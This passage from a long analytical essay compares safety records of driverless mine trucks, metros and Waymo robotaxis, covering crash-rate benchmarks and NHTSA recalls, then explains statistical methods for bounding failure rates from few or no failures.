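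The hours used to calculate these rates are also in doubt. Pascoe and colleagues give a five-year average for the whole site of 921 incidents per million hours, but their yearly rates range from 51 to 858, and an average can't exceed the highest yearly rate. The average and the yearly rates must have been calculated from different hours. If the average leaves out hours from the later years, when driverless trucks did more of the driving, then the true driverless rate is below 866. The 91% fall in incidents that other writers quote for this mine comes from the yearly rates, which combine trucks with and without drivers.

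The difference in injuries is much clearer. The published rates imply about 585,000 hours for manual trucks and 499,000 for driverless ones, which gives 233 and 6 injuries per million hours respectively. No plausible correction to the hours would remove a difference that large. Most of the manual injuries were to the backs, shoulders and necks of drivers, who sat for long periods and were jolted by rough roads and heavy loads of rock. These injuries can't happen with nobody in the cab. So automation removed nearly all the injuries at this mine, though the rate of incidents may barely have changed.

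The types of incidents changed a great deal. Driverless trucks never broke the priority rules with each other, because the control system gives each truck exclusive use of a stretch of road. But they left their lanes 190 times. Trucks stopped at once when they lost their network connection, and in the early stages they braked abruptly from 60 km/h when entering a 20 km/h zone. Both kinds of sudden braking could start a slide on a wet road. The trucks could not detect that a road was wet, so people had to notice the rain and draw a speed zone in the software. The trucks also could not distinguish tumbleweed from a lane divider, and some slid out of their lanes when they suddenly detected an object.

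Even the definition of an incident differed between the two fleets. In 135 of the driverless incidents, the truck detected a machine that might cross its path. A human driver who slowed down for the same machine might well not have reported it. The study at first missed other driverless incidents because its search covered only health and safety, and staff had filed these as "financial". With nobody in the truck, a collision can seem to be only a repair expense.

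### How driverless trucks have failed

The state regulator also publishes short summaries of incidents for the industry. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) covers the 53 summaries that involved driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. The most common type of incident was a manned vehicle entering the path of a driverless truck, which happened in 18 cases, seven of which ended in a collision. Ten other summaries describe a truck losing traction on a wet road. The regulator chose these cases for their lessons, so their proportions may not match those of all incidents. The summaries also don't include hours driven. Australia had 706 driverless haul trucks in 2022, which indicates the rough size of the fleet but not how much the trucks drove over those eleven years.

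One of the seven collisions happened on a night shift in August 2014. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how the control room sent a driverless truck round a turning loop to reach an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A manned water cart, which sprays the roads to keep dust down, was coming the other way. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries. A screen in the cart could show the truck's intended path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck would go. The mine had a procedure on paper for controlling changes to its roads, but word of this change had not reached the driver.

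Better displays would not prevent every such encounter. In another summary, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a driverless truck, which had braked for it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. They point out that the same behaviour on a wet road could kill someone.

The second case involved no collision. According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state's mines department, two driverless trucks stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. The trucks were still connected, but other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system keeps trucks out of a protective zone around any such vehicle. Everyone believed that the trucks themselves had lost their connection and could not move on their own. Two operators went out to drive them away by hand. Staff then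 deactivated the disconnected vehicles in the software. When the last zone disappeared, the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their previous task just as the operators were about to climb aboard. One operator reached the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way.

Each truck had lights showing its mode, but the operators did not look at them. The trucks could not detect a person about to board. Stopping is normally the safe response in a controlled environment, but here the stop worked and the danger came when it ended. The factory deaths during unjamming suggest the same weakness, since a stop protects a worker only if nothing can cancel it while they are there.

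The third case happened in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine on 16 March 2019, when an empty driverless truck slid out of its lane into the path of a loaded one. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* gives their speeds as about 14 and 27 km/h, and nobody was working nearby. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify Jimblebar as the mine that Pascoe and colleagues had studied, where wet roads were already the leading hazard for driverless trucks. The operator therefore had years of warning but had not eliminated this kind of failure, and a short list of known failures helps only if someone can fix them.

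Loss of traction may also reveal a flaw in how the trucks respond. In an earlier incident, a truck slid on an overwatered ramp, and engineers concluded that it "operated as designed". It was designed to brake hard when it left its lane, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that hard braking is the best response to a slide.

### Driverless metros

Metros have run without any staff on the train since 1981. The *World Report on Metro Automation 2018*, from UITP, the international association of public transport operators, counts 64 such lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, with a total length of 1,026 km. UITP expected more than 3,800 km by 2028. Platform doors separated passengers from the track at 77% of the stations, while other stations relied on systems that detect people on the track.

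UITP lists safety among the benefits of automation but gives no accident rate. Its figures for kilometres of line can't serve as the denominator, because they measure how much track exists rather than how much it is used. A sensible denominator would be kilometres travelled by trains for collisions, and passenger boardings for door accidents, since someone could get caught each time a passenger boards.

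A passenger died on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 in 2022. The available account is thin, because OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* is a machine-written summary of news reports. It describes a woman trapped by a platform door and struck when the train moved off. Despite the title, it points to a manual override of the door's safety controls and an emergency stop that came too late. If that is right, the accident has more in common with a technician taping down a gate switch than with a driverless car misreading a street. A barrier that prevents one kind of failure, such as a fall onto the track, can also add a much rarer one, as the platform doors did here by creating the space where she was trapped.

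### Whether the list of kinds is really short

The same situations come up in all three settings. Someone enters to clear a fault and the machine moves, or an override or a wet road removes a condition that the design depended on. Failures in controlled environments seem to be concentrated where people enter or where control lapses. The evidence that there are only a few kinds of failure is weaker.

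Death and injury records include only failures that happened with a person nearby, which partly explains why the recorded failures are concentrated where people enter. Almost everyone who enters a fenced robot cell is there to fix, clean or adjust something, so a high share of maintenance deaths doesn't prove that maintenance is more dangerous per hour than other work within the robot's reach.

Poor reporting probably makes the link between deaths and maintenance look weaker than it is. In Layne's data, the descriptions mention maintenance in 42% of deaths from the first 13 years and 73% from the next 13. The census gave investigators much more room to describe each death from 2011 onward. Layne treats the overall figure of 59% as a lower bound, because a short description is more likely to omit maintenance than to mention it wrongly.

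The mine study offers a better test because it includes incidents with nobody at risk. Pascoe and colleagues assign each driverless incident to one of 31 hazards. On a rough sorting of these, about 40% of the incidents involved another machine, usually one with a person at the controls. About half involved the road surface, an obstacle, a lost connection, or a part of the mine that did not match the software's map or zones. This fits the expected pattern well, but it may be weak evidence, because almost anything that goes wrong in a mine could count as a lapse in a controlled condition.

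The number of kinds of incident depends on how finely an assessor sorts them, as with the misread stop signs. The two types that cover 88% of the Korean accidents describe how people were hurt rather than why, and road crashes would also fall into a handful of types on such a coarse list. The mine's 432 driverless incidents form 19 kinds when sorted by what happened and 31 when sorted by hazard. The manual trucks had more incidents, which form 16 and 24 kinds. Automation therefore did not reduce the number of kinds at this mine, but both fleets worked inside the same boundary, and a comparison with public roads could give a different result.

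Reporting rules also exclude the rarest kinds of machine first. A keyword search can find only the machines for which somebody thought of a keyword, and confidentiality rules remove more. Layne knew the type of robot in 30 of the 41 deaths but could publish it for only 17, because the other 13 involved types with too few cases to disclose. The published list of robot types therefore has four entries.

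It is harder to tell whether new kinds of incident are still appearing. Pascoe and colleagues report that driverless trucks had more incidents each year of types not seen with manual trucks. But the fleet also drove many more hours each year, and the paper does not separate new kinds of incident from repeats of known ones.

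## The record on public roads

Waymo publishes the miles its taxis drive without a human driver, which gives a better denominator for failure rates than factory or metro records do. Factory records omit the hours people spend within a robot's reach, and metro records omit passenger boardings. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers do, but new kinds of failure keep appearing. Most of these have hurt nobody, so they barely affect the crash rate.

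### How often Waymo's cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% lower, but that figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. The uncertainty in such a small count is calculated in a later section.

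The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 predicted by the human benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes nothing about who caused them, so we can't tell how often another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

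Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted. NHTSA is investigating a crash on 23 January 2026 in which a car struck a child pedestrian near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets. It leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles there for a comparison, so the figures above don't cover freeway driving.

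The next step adjusts for where the cars drive within each county. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the quiet half of a county and six in the busy half, and split their miles evenly between the two. Their average is four. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles in the busy half, the fair benchmark is five.

Waymo then corrects for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo divides the reported number by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

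Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less common than the benchmark. This is a useful check because Waymo applies no correction for unreported crashes to that comparison. The airbag figures also help answer the objection that a taxi often travels with nobody inside to be hurt, because a Waymo car's airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

The human benchmark still doesn't fully match Waymo's driving. People crash more often late at night, but the official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, tested the effect of old cars by comparing insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars explains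 little of the difference.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data would not list an untouched car as involved. If a Waymo taxi stops in a lane and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash is not counted in Waymo's rate. The same rule applies to human drivers, but leaving out these crashes could matter more for a machine that often responds to trouble by stopping.

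### What the insurers' researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers took the crash reports that Waymo and other companies had sent to NHTSA and removed duplicates, events that were not crashes, and cases off public roads or with the automation switched off.

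They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted crashes in which an airbag had gone off, but not those in which someone had complained of pain and left the scene. Only 22% qualified, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

Those 64 crashes give a rate of about 1.3 per million miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places and years. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgement adds some uncertainty too, but they would have had to wrongly reject about 136 driverless Waymo crashes to erase the difference.

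IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. This agreement is better evidence for Waymo's analysis than for the underlying data, since IIHS also relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

| City | Driverless miles, millions (Waymo) | Injury crashes per million miles (Waymo) | Human benchmark (Waymo) | Injury crashes (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
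|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer | not covered |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The human benchmark varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's crash rate varies much less. San Francisco has the largest reduction mainly because human drivers crash so often there.

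San Francisco is also where the two analyses differ most, apart from Austin, where IIHS had a small sample. Several things could explain this. The IIHS count includes crashes that only damaged property, and IIHS points out that a minor impact can break an expensive sensor and push the damage over the reporting threshold. Its data also end 18 months earlier. Adjusting the benchmark for location could also make a large difference in San Francisco if Waymo's cars drive mostly on the streets where people crash most.

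### Deaths, and other companies

Nobody can yet show from mileage alone that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles. That rate also includes freeways and country roads. Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small. But it counts deaths under "serious injury or worse", so at most about three of its crashes can have been fatal, not counting any for which it still lacked a police report.

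Much less is known about other companies. IIHS judged that 50 crashes involving Cruise cars, 10 involving Zoox cars and 10 involving other companies' cars were serious enough to report to the police. None of these companies published driverless mileage, so Zoox's ten crashes could reflect either safe driving or very few miles. The evidence for a low crash rate on open roads therefore comes from one company that publishes its mileage voluntarily, and a company with worse results would have less reason to publish.

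### Failures that led to recalls

Companies must tell NHTSA about safety defects in their vehicles, and for a driverless taxi the "recall" is usually a software update. The filings are a good source of varied failures because they describe ones that never injured anyone. The table lists six Waymo recalls filed between May 2025 and November 2026.

| Failure | Events listed | Cars | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
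| Hitting gates and chains | 16 collisions | 1,212 | software update |
| Passing stopped school buses | 12 citations | 3,067 | software update, now under review |
| Driving into a flooded road | 1 | 3,791 | limits on where and when cars drive |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 13 | 3,871 | software update |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 | 4,488 | no final repair; cars kept off freeways |
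| Mishandling an officer's signals | 1 collision | 4,488 | software update |

These recalls involve 17 known collisions in all, compared with about 180 injury crashes in Waymo's safety data. Without the listed events, the injury rate would have been almost the same.

The counts in the table are minimums. For example, the flood filing lists one event, on 20 April 2026, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water on 4 April.

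The oldest failure on the list took the longest to repair. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024 because the software detected or responded to them poorly. NHTSA knew of seven collisions when it asked Waymo about them, and Waymo reported nine more. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already identified the problem, and it finished updating its cars in December 2024, two years after the first collision. It says the new software made such collisions much less likely.

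There had been earlier recalls. In February 2024, Waymo recalled 444 cars because its software misjudged the movement of towed vehicles, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. The agency started from a single incident, but Waymo was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it likely that there had been others.

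NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company's software had long included features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, a Waymo update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Combined with the older features, the new predictions sometimes led a car waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus, and to drive on to clear the way.

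The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and on 22 September Waymo's monitoring found the first case of a car illegally passing a school bus. Police had issued 12 citations for this by 14 November. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It believed the fix made them better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

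Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Austin's school district reported 19 cases to NHTSA since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo had told the district about its software updates, according to The Robot Report. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district also tried to help Waymo train its cars, the failed repair that Koopman cites. Education Week (2026) reports that violations in Austin continued after the December recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta cases happened before September, the August update can't have caused them, and there was probably more than one fault to repair.

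A later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car, so people often fail at this too.

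In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The repair was therefore incomplete, but it may still have helped, because the faulty software was on the road for only about two months and NHTSA had far longer to collect incidents afterwards. None of these counts gives the number of passings per encounter with a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to judge the repair. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, as noted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), though schools were on summer holiday for part of that time.

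### Floods, hand signals and a power cut

The car that drove into the flood had detected the water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car was empty and on a road with a 40 mph limit, and it slowed down for water that it might not be able to cross but did not stop. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, much as a factory keeps its machines out of situations they can't handle. It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall.

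The hand-signal failure, like Koopman's stop-sign example, came from a combination of ordinary conditions. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. A human driver would usually assume that the officer was still there and that the directions still applied. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November 2026, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

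The kind of citywide outage that Koopman had in mind happened in San Francisco in December 2025. A power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. These requests cause little trouble on an ordinary day, when few lights are out. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests arrived together that some cars had to wait for an answer. Waymo then gave the cars information about power cuts so that they would need confirmation less often.

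A driverless car that blocks a road can be dangerous even if nothing hits it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a driverless car blocked an ambulance at the scene of a shooting in Austin. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving. If someone died because of a delay like this, the death would not appear in any crash rate.

### What happened when Waymo added freeways

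Freeways have no cyclists, crossing pedestrians or traffic lights, but traffic moves faster than on city streets, and road crews close lanes with signs and cones. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

The first recorded entries into closed roads happened in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In each case, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to learn about closures and respond to them.

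On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could find and deal with the causes.

On 17 June, NHTSA received Waymo's recall notice for 3,871 cars, which only outlined the repair. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

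The problem recurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide the following week. It filed a second freeway recall on 19 November and still has no final repair. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

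Rivers puts the number of cars in this recall at 4,488, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number from the June recall, which covered only cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's system. The November recall also covers the sixth generation, so 4,488 is more likely to be right.

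Whether the June repair failed depends on how finely an assessor sorts the incidents. Passing a ramp closure sign, driving between cones and trying to get past a police car that was holding back traffic could count as three kinds of failure, in which case Waymo may have repaired one kind and then met another. If they all count as entering a closed part of the freeway, the repair didn't work. The broader category seems more useful here, because a road worker standing in the closed lane is in the same danger however the car got there.

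The incidents were also clustered, as 15 of the 24 entries into closed lanes and construction zones happened on three days. Several cars with the same software were probably meeting the same roadworks, so the 24 entries are not independent events. Waymo's safety data do not list freeway miles separately, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

### Faults that every car shares

In each of the four recall filings from the gate recall to the June freeway recall, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. They all ran the affected software, so a car could fail without being damaged or badly built.

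Shared software makes a fleet's failures less predictable than those of the same number of human drivers, even when the average is the same. Suppose that 3,000 drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking up some dangerous habit in a given year. About three of them will, and more than ten would be very unlikely. Now suppose that 3,000 taxis share their software, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an update introduces the habit. The expected number of affected cars is still three, but the actual number is zero in nearly every year and 3,000 in a year when such an update occurs. A failure rate calculated from ten years without such an update would not reflect this risk.

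Sharing software also has a large advantage, because an update can reach every car quickly. Waymo put its school bus update on every car in 12 days, and it restricted driving on roads likely to flood on the day of the incident described in its filing. Nobody can retrain 3,000 human drivers that fast. But the August update that caused the school bus failure spread through the fleet in the same way, and police issued 12 citations within about two months.

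### Where the new kinds came from

Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. At least four of the six recalls in the table concern failures Waymo first recorded after that. This looks like the heavy tail of failure types in Koopman's example.

Only some of these failures fit that description. The flood and the hidden police officer are good candidates, since each seems to have happened only once or twice in a very large number of miles on ordinary streets. But the school bus fault that Waymo described did not exist before the August 2025 update, so earlier driving could not have revealed it. The freeway failures could not happen to paying passengers until Waymo offered freeway rides. These failures appeared because Waymo changed the software or widened the operational design domain, and would have appeared even if the tail on city streets had been short.

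Recalls are also a poor sample of the kinds of failure. A failure leads to a recall only if the company or the regulator decides that it is a safety defect, and both may have become more willing to do so as the fleet grew. We therefore can't infer from six recalls how many kinds remain. To estimate that number, an assessor would need a log of every failure, including trivial ones, with the date, mileage and software version.

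## Estimating a failure rate from few or no failures

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death in 271.3 million driverless miles, and a welding cell may run for years without hurting anyone. Records with so few failures can't give a precise failure rate, but they can rule out rates above a limit that is simple to calculate.

### When nothing has failed

Under the Poisson model, the probability of seeing no failure in exposure T is e^(−λT), where λ is the failure rate. The higher the rate, the more surprising a clean record becomes. The zero-failure bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

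e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

An assessor who has seen no failure in T can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. The bound is 4.6/T at 99% confidence and 0.7/T at 50%. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, mentions that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, so it is worth checking that two bounds use the same confidence level before comparing them.

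Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that the gate stops on its robots have fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the strict end of performance level d. It needs 3 / 10⁻⁷, or 30 million, failure-free hours. A thousand robots running 8,000 hours a year each would take 3.75 years to accumulate them. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the lenient end of level d, would take the same robots four and a half months.

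These hours count only if somebody would have noticed a failure. A broken gate switch looks normal until the gate opens, so the manufacturer has to test every gate before it can say there were no failures.

The same 30 million hours give a much weaker limit on injuries. If technicians are within reach for ten minutes of each eight-hour shift, as in the earlier example, they are exposed for 625,000 of those hours. With no injuries in that time, the limit is 4.8 injuries per million hours of exposure.

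### Kalra and Paddock's calculation, ten years later

US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. They estimated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

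Since real fleets will have some deaths, they also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a death rate. The relative width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to have that many.

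| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed | Time for 100 test cars | Time at Waymo's pace in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, after no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 48 years |
| Death rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 500 years | 60 years |

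Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation. The last column of the table shows how much has changed since then. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles between December 2025 and June 2026 in the four cities included in its published totals for both months. Waymo has also passed the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to detect a 20% lower rate of injuries.

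In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes 100 cars, whereas 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Statistics can show afterwards that most airliner types were safe, but it is hard to tell at certification whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

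Strigini's distinction seems to me a correct reading of the 2016 report, and it also limits what we can prove from Waymo's mileage. The public faced the risk while Waymo collected those miles, and a company launching a new system today starts again with almost none.

### When a few things have failed

For a small count, an assessor can look up the range of expected numbers that is compatible with it and divide both ends by the exposure. These are the exact Poisson limits at 95% confidence:

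| Failures seen | Two-sided interval | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 6.30 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 7.75 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 10.51 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 16.96 |

The interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the last column allows the full 5% at the upper end, as the 3/T bound does. For other counts k, a spreadsheet can calculate the interval from the chi-squared distribution. The lower end is half the distribution's 2.5% point with 2k degrees of freedom, and the upper end is half its 97.5% point with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom.

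Waymo's published reductions imply three serious-injury crashes, which matches the city figures of one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. Dividing 0.62 and 8.77 by 271.3 million miles gives an interval from 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21. The reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%, if chance is the only source of error.

The count is worth checking against Waymo's downloadable crash list, because one or two corrections would change it a lot. An earlier version of that list missed the injury flag on eight crashes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report does, because the human benchmark also comes from police reports. Until Waymo obtains the report, it marks the crash as "unknown". But missing reports are unlikely to reverse the comparison, because the upper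 limit would reach the benchmark only with about 40 more serious crashes.

With only three events, it makes sense to read about each one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* describes an early one in San Francisco, in which a driver fleeing the police sideswiped a Waymo car and another vehicle, then hit two pedestrians on the pavement. Excluding this crash from the count because Waymo was not at fault would be unfair, since the benchmark also includes human drivers who were not at fault.

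A 100% reduction can be weak evidence when the mileage is low. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, the zero-failure bound over 67.1 million miles is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, the bound over 8.6 million miles is 0.35, above the benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers would also have no serious-injury crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. In Austin, where the benchmark is 0.17, the result depends on how the assessor allocates the error. The upper limit is 0.14, below the benchmark, if all the error goes at the top, and about 0.175, just above it, if the error is split between the two ends.

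These calculations treat the benchmark as exactly known. Chance variation in the human data matters little, because Waymo shows that it barely changes the interval once the benchmark covers more than 100 million miles. Errors in how Waymo constructs the benchmark, or changes in human driving, could matter more. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024.

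At the 2024 death rate, the zero-failure test requires 250 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven more than that, but it doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. A single death would raise the requirement to 4.74 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸), or about 395 million miles.

### The limits described in 1993

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before car makers did. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. A test would need 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show this by the zero-failure bound, or about 340,000 years for one machine.

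Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that no statistical method available to them avoided such enormous amounts of testing. Extrapolating from past improvements did not help, and neither did running several separately written versions of a program and voting on their outputs. Calculating the reliability of the combined versions requires assuming that they fail independently, and testing that assumption is just as infeasible.

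Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, using Bayesian statistics, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In this approach, an assessor starts with a prior, which expresses their beliefs about the failure rate by giving a probability to each possible rate. The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance that this rate would have produced the observed record, and rescales the results to add up to one.

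If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability of surviving a further exposure s after a clean record of length T is

T / (T + s)

After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand without failure is therefore only one half. Strigini recalls in the 2025 thread that, for commercial aviation, the limited operation before certification "added almost nothing" to what an assessor could already claim. Strong claims need strong evidence from other sources, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this evidence was good enough.

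Airliners were certified anyway, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how that could be reasonable. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, but a new type might make only about a thousand test flights before certification. At that point, a regulator needs enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet, not for the type's whole lifetime. Those months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet.

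The formula above gives a rough guide to how fast a fleet can grow. The fleet has a 50% chance of doubling its total exposure without a failure, and a 91% chance of increasing it by a tenth without one. An assessor with good prior evidence can justify faster growth.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

When there are few failures, the result can depend heavily on the prior, and most assessors can't honestly say how likely they think every possible failure rate is. They may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this system meets its design target". Conservative Bayesian inference uses only such statements. Among all the priors consistent with them, it takes the one that gives the least favourable answer.

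Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to autonomous cars. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below a target ε, and wants confidence c that it is below a less strict limit p. If there have been no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. Rates much higher than p would be easier to rule out, so they would make the answer look better. The failure-free mileage needed is then approximately

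n = ln[ c / (1 − c) × (1 − θ) / θ ] / (p − ε)

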